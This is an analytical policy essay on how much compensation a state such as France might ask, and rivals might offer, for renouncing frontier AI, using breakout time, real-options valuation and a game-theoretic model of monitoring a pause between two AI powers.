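# Pricing retained breakout capacity into compensation for renouncing frontier AI

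## What a state renounces and what it keeps

Frontier AI means AI systems at least as capable as any built so far. Developers train such a system, called a model, by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to process a vast body of data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines the frontier by the scale of this training and adds that models of this scale may pose significant risks to national security. Because many of these risks cross borders, several researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would limit or give up frontier development.

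A state that gives up frontier AI is a renouncing state. It forgoes possible revenue and military advantage and becomes more dependent on foreign suppliers, so it may want compensation. The paying states, which may be its rivals or allies, provide that compensation and rely on its promise. The promise is usually narrower than the word "renounce" suggests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, works with a similar ceiling and adds limits on research into getting more capability from the same computing power. Existing models stay in use. A state can therefore comply fully and still own most of what it would need to break the promise.

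The capacity a state retains to resume frontier development is called latency. Breakout is resuming that development, openly or in secret, and breakout time is the number of months between deciding to break out and reaching the forbidden capability. A shorter breakout time means more latency. Other states care about breakout time because it limits their response window, the time they have to detect a breakout and respond before it becomes decisive.

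### What France would still have

France is a convenient example because it is not one of the two leading AI states but has companies that want to reach the frontier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted mainly the United States and China as frontier states in January 2025. It named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities. The obvious French company is Mistral, which *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) suggests as the country's national base for building and adapting models. Suppose that France signed a renunciation and honoured it.

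A state that renounces frontier AI would keep its data centres running. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, divides a developer's computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. All three use the same chips. A French data centre that answers queries for hospitals and tax offices could therefore train a forbidden model if it had enough chips and could link them closely enough. According to Barnett, a small cluster can run a finished frontier model, but training one takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A country that serves its whole population with AI could come to own that many for that purpose alone.

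Mistral's engineers would still adapt existing models for French firms and ministries, which would keep their skills fresh. Barnett notes that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. The risk of being noticed offers some protection against a hidden breakout, but not against an open one.

A state could also keep copies of its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. France could delete Mistral's weights, but Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to other states that no copy had survived. Training data raises the same difficulty. Some of the largest known datasets exceed 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about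 128 million books. Storing that much text costs little compared with collecting and cleaning it. The state's researchers would also still know which methods worked, which failed, and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong, and much of this knowledge isn't recorded in any file.

France could not give up all of these things equally well even if it wanted to. Inspectors can count chips and watch them leave the country. They can search for stored weights but can never be sure they have found them all, and they cannot remove what engineers remember. Every renunciation therefore leaves a minimum of latency in place, and the parties can bargain only over latency above that minimum, which is mostly hardware and organisation.

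An estimate of several months to well over a year seems reasonable for a French breakout, though the figures don't support anything more exact. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take twelve. Training the most capable systems then takes months, according to Belfield. France could skip the construction if it had kept large data centres. If it had never reached the frontier, it would also need time to catch up on research, which the construction times don't include.

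### The nuclear origin of the idea

The notion of latency comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes states that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have not. Ward-Jackson and McBride take Japan as the clearest case. It has a large civilian nuclear industry, substantial stocks of separated plutonium and the industrial capacity to turn them into weapons, but it remains formally non-nuclear. Iran is the more contentious example.

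The "AI latency" proposal for Europe uses "latency" in a milder sense. European states would be able to build a "good enough" model if foreign suppliers cut them off in a crisis, but they would not be expected to reach the frontier. States paying for renunciation would worry about a return to the frontier. Much the same chips, data and engineers serve both purposes, so a renouncing state may want to keep them for legitimate reasons rather than to cheat.

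Two observations by Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, apply quite directly to AI. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024), Ford describes latency as a continuum of how close states are to a weapon, and as nearly universal, since almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it really wanted to. Nobody can erase the know-how, so complete irreversibility is an illusion. Ford also stresses that the owner matters as much as the equipment. Iran's uranium enrichment alarms far more people than Germany's share in an enrichment consortium does.

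Ford traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters accepted that no international guard could stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own soil. They relied on other countries having similar plants, so that "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". On this view, one state's latency deters another from exploiting its own.

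The analogy is weaker for materials. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state with neither cannot build one. AI has no single material of this kind. Chips come closest, and the supply of new ones is easier to control than nuclear supplies. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear control list, against one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. But control over ASML affects only future chips, and France's latency consists of the chips it already has.

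The number of chips that a breakout needs also changes over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued, a training run that occupies 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 of the same chips in two years on the lowest estimate, and fewer than 30 on the highest. Such a wide range is hard to plan around. Limits on research should slow the decline, although Barnett expects them to be difficult to enforce and verify across borders.

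A state close to building nuclear weapons also has a fixed target, because a first bomb takes roughly the same amount of material whenever the state decides to build it. In AI, the time needed to catch up changes even when everyone complies. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind a leader when both stop, while installed computing power keeps doubling every six months for permitted uses. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's halted level on the first day of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years of perfect compliance. The inputs are illustrative and the decimals are not meaningful, but the decline follows from the growing stock of chips.

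AI progress also speeds itself up, because a stronger model helps researchers build its successor, whereas enriching one pound of uranium does nothing to speed up the next. *AI Breakout Time* infers that progress will be fastest in the last stretch towards a dangerous capability, and that estimates of breakout time will carry large errors. The post therefore recommends a target of two to three years for AI, compared with one year in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, so that governments would still have about a year to react if an estimate were bad.

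### Two kinds of bargain

In a mutual pause, rivals stop together. Gan models a bargain of this type. Plan A, the central recommendation of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is one between the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty text for another, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each rival mainly receives the other's restraint, and money may never change hands. Each is both a renouncing state and a paying state, so each keeps some latency and has to worry about the other's.

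In a one-sided renunciation, a frontier power keeps developing frontier AI and pays other states not to. Dennis and colleagues describe how frontier states could commit to sharing financial windfalls and useful technologies with other states to keep them from pursuing risky development of their own. If the commitment is credible, a recipient may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the benefits than by entering an expensive race it would probably lose. France would most likely be offered this kind of bargain, since it has ambitions at the frontier but no lead to trade away.

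Breakout time can move in different directions under these two bargains. During a mutual pause, the frontier stays fixed while chips accumulate, so breakout time shrinks. If the paying state continues development, the frontier advances while the renouncing state's stored weights and unused know-how become outdated, which should lengthen breakout time. But a follower also learns from an active leader, and in Gan's calibration this diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. The net effect depends largely on how the agreement defines the forbidden capability. Breakout may become harder each year if France is forbidden to match whatever the leader has, but it probably becomes easier if the agreement sets a fixed level of danger.

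### What compensation can consist of

Dennis and colleagues sort the benefits that frontier states could share into three groups. The first is resources for developing AI, namely computing power, technical talent, data and information about training methods. The second is access to finished systems through applications, an interface that the provider controls or openly released models. The third is money, such as a share of AI company profits or of tax revenue. Security guarantees also belong on the list, although they fit none of these groups. Scher and colleagues mention security, alongside access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, as a benefit that could draw reluctant states into their agreement.

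Some of these payments, most plainly chips, add to the capacity that the agreement is meant to contain. Belfield makes access to advanced chips a key incentive for joining and reserves imports for states that accept international safeguards, but a state could also use those chips in a breakout. Computing power rented over the internet avoids part of this problem because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, the provider can reduce or withdraw it. The same is true of access to a model whose weights stay with the provider. Model access is also cheap to give. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that a model is code, which anyone can copy for free, although running the copy still takes chips. Cash leaves breakout capacity roughly unchanged unless the recipient spends it on data centres.

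Revocable benefits suit the paying states better than the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could go back on their commitments and leave a country that had planned around those commitments more dependent than before. If France had let its engineers disperse and its data centres close, it would have little to fall back on.

No published AI proposal appears to put an explicit price on latency. *AI Breakout Time* sets a target in years but attaches no payment to it. Dennis and colleagues discuss making benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, which differs from scaling payments to the capacity a state keeps. Gan comes closest by linking the length of the response window to the cost of deterring a secret advance, but that cost is for monitoring, not a payment to the state that abstains.

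Any such price would have to reflect how retained capacity affects both sides. If France keeps its large data centres, it gives up less than if it dismantled them, so its asking price, the least compensation it would accept, ought to be lower. But France could then break its promise within months, so the paying states' top price, the most they would give, ought to be lower too. An agreement is possible only if the top price is at least as high as the asking price. Retaining more capacity could therefore make a bargain easier to reach or rule it out, depending on which price falls more.

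## How retained capacity lowers the price a state asks

Economists value the freedom to restart a project as a real option, an opportunity to invest later without any duty to do so. The name comes from financial options, contracts that let the holder buy a share at a fixed price. In *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, Dixit and Pindyck (1995) describe business opportunities as "rights but not obligations to take some action in the future". The right to develop frontier AI fits this description because a government can use it this year, save it for later or let it lapse.

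An example in the same article, about a drug company, shows why such a right has a value of its own. A factory would cost the company $80 million and bring in either $130 million or $50 million in revenue, with equal odds. If the company builds at once, it makes $10 million on average. If it can wait until it knows the revenue, it builds only in the good case and makes $50 million half the time, or $25 million on average. The extra $15 million comes from avoiding the loss in the bad case.

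The right to start a project later can be valuable even if the project would lose money today. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, estimates the value of a software firm's option to enter the database market. Entry would cost $500 million, and the expected profits are worth only $226 million. Under standard option pricing, a five-year right to enter is still worth $56 million, because database firms' fortunes vary so much that entry could become profitable. A government with no plan for a frontier AI programme could likewise want payment for promising never to start one.

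### Suspending a project and abandoning it

Martin and Brandão's *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy* summarizes the economist Avinash Dixit's 1989 model of entry and exit. An active firm and an idle firm are options on each other, because the active firm can stop and the idle one can start as the price of their product moves at random. According to *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, a paper comparing such models, Dixit's firm loses its equipment to rust as soon as it stops using it. Every return therefore costs as much as the first entry.

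*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) allows for mothballing, in which the owner pays to keep idle equipment in working order and can restart it for less than the price of a replacement. After abandoning a project, the owner can restart only by investing again. A mothballed project is worth at least as much as an abandoned one, and usually more, because its owner can still abandon it later. The difference depends on the costs of closing, upkeep and restarting. *An Investment Model with Switching Costs and the Option to Abandon* (Zervos, Oliveira and Duckworth, 2016) shows that the best strategy for a project with these choices can take eight different forms.

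Martin and Brandão apply the mothballing model to drillships, which drill for oil in deep water. After oil prices crashed in 2014, owners idled much of the fleet, and 52 of the world's 109 drillships were out of service in December 2018. In the main calculation, a working ship is worth $363 million and a mothballed one $341 million. A firm that has no ship, but could invest $346.5 million in one at any time, holds an option worth $287 million. Keeping a mothballed ship is therefore worth about $54 million more than holding only the option to invest, even though the ship's owner must pay about $5.5 million a year for upkeep and $60 million to reactivate it.

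Higher costs can eliminate this advantage. Martin and Brandão find that the owner should scrap the ship if upkeep exceeds about $7 million a year or reactivation exceeds about $85 million. Mothballing also pays only if the market is uncertain enough that rental rates vary by more than roughly 30% a year. *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit* (Guerra, Kort, Nunes and colleagues, 2018) likewise finds that mothballing pays only if uncertainty is large enough and the price trend is favourable enough.

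A renouncing state would probably have low upkeep costs, because its data centres and engineers would still earn money from permitted work. Shipping has two kinds of lay-up that roughly match different levels of latency. In a warm lay-up, the owner keeps part of the crew and can return to work quickly. In a cold lay-up, the whole crew leaves, which makes upkeep cheaper but restarting more expensive. France would be close to a warm lay-up if Mistral's engineers went on adapting existing models, while a country that stored its chips and let its engineers leave would be in a cold one.

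People may be harder to bring back than machines. Dixit and Pindyck's article describes how American farmers and metal producers kept operating through very low prices in the mid-1980s. Closing would have scattered their specialised workers to other industries and places, and bringing them back together after a recovery would have been expensive.

The drillship model also shows that stopping makes a later restart less likely. Running a ship costs $125,000 a day, and the average daily rate at the time of the study was about $114,000. The owner of a working ship should keep running it at that loss and idle it only if the rate falls below about $69,000. But the owner of a mothballed ship should leave it idle until the rate reaches about $203,000, and a firm without a ship should wait for $384,000. Similarly, a state that had stopped frontier development would need a stronger reason to resume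 than it would have needed to continue, and that reason would have to be stronger the more it had dismantled.

### The asking price, step by step

Let V be the value to the state of developing frontier AI now, beyond anything the agreement still permits. If the state renounced frontier AI and kept no breakout capacity, it would lose all of V, so its asking price would be V. Any benefit it gets from other states' restraint counts as part of the payment.

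Suppose the state could restart instantly. Let p be the chance that it will ever want to restart, discounted because a future benefit is worth less than the same benefit today. A 70% chance of wanting to restart in seven years, discounted at 5% a year, gives a p of about 0.5. Restarting would recover V, so the option to restart is worth pV at signing, and the asking price falls to V − pV.

A real restart takes time, and a late arrival is worth less than a prompt one. Let t be the breakout time in months and h the delay that halves the value of arriving. With a delay of h months the state recovers half of V, with 2h months a quarter, and so on. Multiplying the option by 2^(−t/h) gives the asking price for any breakout time:

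**A(t) = V − pV × 2^(−t/h)**

This formula is a simplification made for this text, and the numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any country. With V = 100, p = 0.5 and h = 12 months, a breakout time of six months makes 2^(−6/12) about 0.71, so the option is worth 35.4 and the asking price is 64.6. The price rises to 75 at 12 months and 87.5 at 24 months, and reaches 100 only if the state keeps no breakout capacity. Each added month of breakout time raises the price by less than the one before, with an average increase of about 1.7 per month between six and 12 months and about 1.0 between 12 and 24 months.

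Upkeep and restart costs raise the asking price again. Suppose a restart costs 10, paid only if it happens, and upkeep costs 5 in total. At a six-month breakout time, the option is then worth 0.5 × (70.7 − 10) − 5, or 25.4, and the asking price is 74.6 instead of 64.6. At 36 months, the same costs exceed the value of the option, so the state would do better to dismantle the capacity.

The formula also keeps p constant, although the drillship thresholds suggest that p falls as restarting becomes harder. If p were 0.5 at a six-month breakout time but only 0.3 at 24 months, the asking price at 24 months would be 92.5, not 87.5. Assuming that a restart recovers only V, by contrast, understates how much latency lowers the price. A government that can choose its moment will restart when frontier AI looks unusually valuable, much as the drug company builds only when revenue is high.

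V is also the wrong starting point for a state that would have waited to learn more anyway. Such a state should charge only for the future choices that the agreement removes. Without an agreement, the drug company would wait, because waiting is worth $25 million and building now only $10 million. If it promised not to build this year but stayed free to build next year, it would lose nothing and could accept a token payment.

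### When latency hardly changes the price

The discount for latency depends heavily on p and h. The table keeps V at 100 and changes one of them at a time.

| Case | 6-month breakout time | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main example: p = 0.5, h = 12 months | 64.6 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Restart unlikely: p = 0.1, h = 12 months | 92.9 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| Late arrival nearly worthless: p = 0.5, h = 3 months | 87.5 | 96.9 | 99.8 |
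| Late arrival still useful: p = 0.5, h = 36 months | 55.5 | 60.3 | 68.5 |

A state that never expects to restart frontier AI development gains almost nothing from being able to. Its government may have concluded that frontier AI is too dangerous, or it may value the payments too much to risk losing them. Equipment alone is poor evidence of how likely a state is to restart. *A Dynamic Model of Cleanup* (2013) finds that owners of oil and gas sites widely use "temporary" closure to avoid the cost of cleaning them up. A state might likewise keep a large data centre for an unrelated reason, such as the jobs it provides. In that case, its short breakout time would lower its asking price very little.

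Latency is also worth little to its owner if the first state to reach some level of capability takes most of the gains. In Gan's scenario, a developer working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It covers the second half of that distance, on Gan's index of capability, in about three months. A rival on the same path but three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. If the leader could then lock in its advantage, three months might even be too high a value for h.

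Damodaran argues that a business option has its full value when the firm holds an exclusive right to the later investment, such as a drug patent, and no value when the opportunity gives the firm no competitive advantage. A national right to develop frontier AI is not exclusive, so the drillship figures are too favourable a guide. Martin and Brandão assume that the firm's opportunity to invest stays open indefinitely and that no competitor takes it.

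A state with a small discount may still ask a low price if V is low. In a contest with one winner, V includes the chance of losing. Suppose France had a 6% chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 and competing would cost it 10, so V was 50. With p at 0.5, h at three months and a breakout time of six months, France would ask for about 44, which is 87.5% of V but less than the 64.6 in the main example.

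A state that arrives late could also keep some of the value indefinitely. A French model that trailed the frontier by two years might still be better than anything the agreement allowed, and useful to the army or to ministries that couldn't rely on foreign suppliers. If 40% of V survives any delay and only the other 60% halves every 12 months, the asking price at a 24-month breakout time would be 72.5 instead of 87.5. This pattern seems more realistic for a middle power that mainly wants independence, while winner-takes-all seems more plausible for a state that wants AI for military dominance.

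### If rivals keep advancing

Breakout time can lengthen while the paying state keeps developing, so the renouncing state should use in the formula the breakout time it expects on the day it might restart. Suppose breakout time starts at six months and grows by six months for every year of renunciation. If the state expects to want to restart after two years, it should use 18 months. With the other inputs of the main example unchanged, its asking price is then 82.3 instead of 64.6. In a mutual pause, growing computing power can shorten breakout time and so lower the asking price.

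A state could recover some of the lost ground, because followers learn from leaders. In Gan's model, this diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining capability gap each month, about 10.6% in the calibration. A follower with no useful research of its own would never catch a leader that advanced steadily. Its gap would settle at about 9.4 months of the leader's progress (1 ÷ 0.106), where each month's learning offsets the leader's progress that month. A state that restarted 30 months behind would be about 15 months behind after a year and 11 after two.

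These lags are rough because Gan fits the diffusion rate to the AI Futures Project's judgements about how far behind a follower is and how fast it could catch up. Treating the leader's progress as steady is also a simplification, since progress accelerates in Gan's scenario. The follower's own research would narrow the gap, while secrecy at the leading companies would widen it. A state could fall years behind during a renunciation and still keep some of its option's value, but it would have to expect to return as a follower, even if it was close to the frontier when it signed.

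Rivals also change h, the delay that halves the value of arriving. If every state has stopped, a state that takes a year to restart loses a year of benefits, but no one else has used the year to get ahead. If others continue, they can win customers and military advantages that a latecomer may never recover. h is therefore shorter in a one-sided renunciation than in a mutual pause that holds. At a six-month breakout time, cutting h from 12 months to three raises the asking price from 64.6 to 87.5, even if the state's own capacity stays the same.

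Waiting can still be worthwhile when competitors move ahead. *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* returns to the drug company and supposes that a rival takes $20 million of its revenue while it waits. Waiting is then worth $15 million, down from $25 million but still more than the $10 million from building at once. If the rival takes $30 million, waiting is no better than building at once. A renouncing state would similarly gain something for its lost time, because it could see from other countries' experience whether frontier AI was profitable and safe. That knowledge would be worth more if the paying state published what it learned.

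### Whether governments reason this way

A reasonable objection is that no government could fill in these numbers. Martin and Brandão could use eight years of drillship rental rates, but no state can look up the market value of its frontier programme, and part of V is military security or prestige. In *Real Options Analysis*, a critique of the field, Borison adds that proponents of each valuation method rarely spell out its assumptions, so readers often have to infer them. A precise asking price for France would therefore deserve little trust.

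Governments may not think in terms of options. A minister who agrees to dismantle a data centre will probably have left office before the country wants it back, and voters may care more about the jobs there than about breakout time. Evidence from business suggests that people can act on option value without calculating it. Dixit and Pindyck's article cites a 1987 study by Lawrence Summers, which found that companies demanded a median return of 15% before investing, when interest cost them about 4% after tax relief. Dixit and Pindyck think these managers understood the value of keeping their options open, although other observers saw short-sightedness.

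*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* provides more direct support. It compares the investments of Canadian copper mines with the prices at which they should invest under option theory, and finds that the theory explains the timing and size of the investments well. But mine owners can watch the copper price and have their own money at stake. The result makes option reasoning plausible for the commercial part of a government's decision but gives little evidence about the rest.

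The discount is the same fraction of V whatever V is. Dividing the formula by V leaves 1 − p × 2^(−t/h), so a state with a six-month breakout time in the main example asks for 64.6% of V whether V is 10 billion euros or 500 billion. Negotiators could therefore discuss the discount for latency even if they disagreed about the value of frontier AI.

Officials would still need to estimate p and h, but rough ranges may be enough. Suppose they know only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7 and h is between six and 24 months. The asking price could then be 41% to 85% of V at a six-month breakout time, and 65% to 98% at 24 months. These ranges are too wide to set a price. The difference between the two prices is less uncertain, because the same p and h apply to both. Across the full ranges of p and h, lengthening breakout time from six to 24 months raises the asking price by 10% to 33% of V.

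The direction of the effect is even more certain. As long as the state might want to restart and would gain something by arriving late, a longer breakout time raises its asking price, leaving aside upkeep costs and any bargaining leverage from latency. To convert the percentages into money, the parties would need a figure for V. They could use the price of a renunciation with no latency, if they could agree on it, and treat the price of each lesser renunciation as a fraction of that amount.

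## How retained capacity lowers what rivals will pay

States that pay France to renounce frontier AI get a promise and time to act if France breaks it. Suppose France would need 12 months to break out, and the paying states would need two months to put a response in place. Inspectors would then have ten months to notice the breakout. If France kept enough chips and staff to break out in six months, inspectors would have only four. The paying states could make up for the lost time by inspecting more closely, but that costs more, so they should offer less for the renunciation.

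In Gan's model of a pause between two AI powers, the cost of monitoring rises quickly. Neither country pays the other, but both have to pay for monitoring, and neither will pay more than the pause is worth to it. A state that pays another to renounce frontier AI faces much the same limit.

### Four possible outcomes

The model has two governments, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop research on stronger AI models for 36 months. At a review date, each government chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret, and its payoff depends on both choices.

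| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---:|---:|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs are in arbitrary units and leave out the cost of monitoring. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, in which case the first takes all of it. A catastrophe would destroy both values, and its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

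If both countries comply, each has a 90% chance of a value of 3 at a cost of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 2.5. A country that breaks out unanswered has an 80% chance of 5 at a cost of 0.8, for 3.2. If the two race, each has a 60% chance of 3 at the same cost, for 1.0. A country that waits while its rival breaks out has an 80% chance of only surviving, which is worth 1, at a cost of 0.2, for 0.6.

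The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, but both would do better if both paused. Without monitoring, they would race and each get a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can change this if it produces evidence in time. Gan assumes that findings about a secret programme arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month, and that each country pays 27m in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what the money might buy. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre, install cameras to make sure none leave, check records of what the chips have computed, and re-run a sample of that work. Most of the methods it surveys still need years of development, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

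Evidence of a breakout deters a government only if the other country would act on it. In the model, the other country gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts its own programme, which leads to a race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. A government considering a breakout can therefore predict that the other country would do better by restarting.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

Let w be the response window in months. The chance that a secret programme escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. A breakout therefore pays 3.2 with that probability and 1.0 otherwise. It is no better than complying if

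1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

**m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383**

The temptation to break out, ξ (xi), compares how much an unanswered breakout adds to the payoff from racing (2.2) with how much cooperation adds (1.5). The required monitoring is inversely proportional to the response window, w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

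With a 12-month window, deterring a breakout requires a detection rate of about 0.032 a month, or one detection every 31 months on average. At that rate, inspectors would discover a breakout in time in only 32% of cases. This is enough to deter because a successful breakout leaves the cheat just 0.7 better off than cooperating, while being discovered leaves it 1.5 worse off.

The countries must also agree to pay. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs 27 per unit, so the most that either will accept is

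**m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556**

The two bounds meet at a response window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth. A longer window makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat will still race.

A cautious government might want more than deterrence, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 50%, even with a 12-month window, would take about 0.058 findings a month and cost 1.56, more than the gain of 1.5. The countries in this example could therefore pay for enough monitoring to make a breakout unattractive, but not enough to make it likely to fail.

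### A window that shrinks during compliance

Gan measures the follower's breakout time as the months a secret programme would need to reach the level at which the leader halted. The response window is that time minus any delay before the leader can restart. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and in the model, four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. Each year of compliance would therefore double the speed at which the follower's own research starts.

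| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the pause stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, less than a third of the way through the five-year pause in Plan A, which Gan set out to test. Neither country has cheated by then, and the gap between their best models has not changed since they signed.

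A fixed standard for inspectors fails in the same way. If inspectors can find a secret programme within ten months, they would find it in time at the start of the pause. A year later, the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so the same inspectors would find the programme too late.

The underlying difficulty is a commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself now against an action that may benefit it later. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that this can make a bargain fail even when both sides have full information. A state that expects to grow stronger would like to offer its rival concessions to avoid war, but it can't credibly promise to keep making them once it is stronger. The bargain fails if power shifts in one period by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. For example, if war destroys 20% of what they are fighting over and both are patient,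 a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the probability of victory is enough to cause a war.

A short breakout time makes such a large and rapid shift possible. In Powell's examples, the balance of power itself changes, and states can see the change coming. During an AI pause, the visible gap in capability stays the same while the capacity to close it grows. A paying state that only compared the two countries' best models would therefore overestimate how much time it had.

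Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the window needed to 3.45 months and keeps the agreement supportable until month 31.8. After that, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule. Doubling the cost raises the window needed to 13.8 months, which is more than the 12 months the follower has on the first day, so no agreement is possible.

Each month the leader needs to restart also shortens the agreement by about four months. The last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

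The countries could also make the pause more valuable. Gan considers a term requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors verifying it. In the example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

### Whether computing power grows that fast

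The dates depend heavily on the assumed six-month doubling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has a slower figure, a November 2026 estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. The series consists of short reports from a research group that tracks AI trends. The group's other estimates differ because they measure different things.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
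| Each country's installed computing power | 4× | 6 months | Gan (assumed) |
| Computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 8.7 months | Epoch AI |
| Total capacity of AI chips, average since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 6 months | Epoch AI |
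| Computing power used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

The total stock of chips is the closest match to the quantity in the model, since a government could divert chips from any permitted use into a secret programme. That stock grows more slowly than Gan assumes. OpenAI's growth matches the assumption, but one fast-growing company is a poor guide to a whole country. The training figure measures the size of single projects, which a pause would halt. Quarterly additions count only new chips, and the total stock would keep rising even if sales stopped growing.

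None of these figures shows what would happen during a pause. Companies might order fewer chips if they could no longer train frontier models, but Gan treats the growth of computing power as given.

When Gan shortens the doubling time to three months, the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A rough extrapolation of the same trend to a nine-month doubling time suggests a date near month 27. This indicates that the recent slowdown in chip growth would extend the period in which an agreement is supportable by months rather than years.

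### Rivals that are nearly equal

In the main example, the follower's own research would run at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability, so it depends on learning from the leader. That learning slows as the gap closes, which is why the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down like this.

Gan therefore tests stronger followers, all six months behind. If the follower's research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, the agreement lasts until month 8.0. At 42%, it lasts only until month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and no agreement is possible unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Halving the cost of monitoring would be enough for an agreement to start.

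China probably falls between the weak follower and the equal one. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, close to the assumed six. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in the model, China's own research could run at about 37% of the American speed. An agreement would then last between 2.5 and eight months. National totals are a crude measure, because neither country would put every chip into one programme. Even so, a pause between the United States and China could be much shorter than the main example suggests.

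If two countries have equally capable models, the original response window disappears, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. A pause can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If six months of full-speed progress gives a decisive lead, no agreement is possible. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

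Unequal prospects make the last supportable date earlier. If the leader expects to win 55% of control in a race instead of half, it has more reason to cooperate, but the follower has less. The date then falls to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader expects 60%. Compensating the follower could correct some of this imbalance, though the model includes no such payment.

### How much the dates depend on the inputs

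Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Different inputs can change the result completely. In the AI development scenario behind the model, the risk of catastrophe is 80% in a race, twice the 40% used in the game, and 2.3% under cooperation. With those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower.

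Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement is then supportable only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth much less and the agreement stops being supportable at month 0.1.

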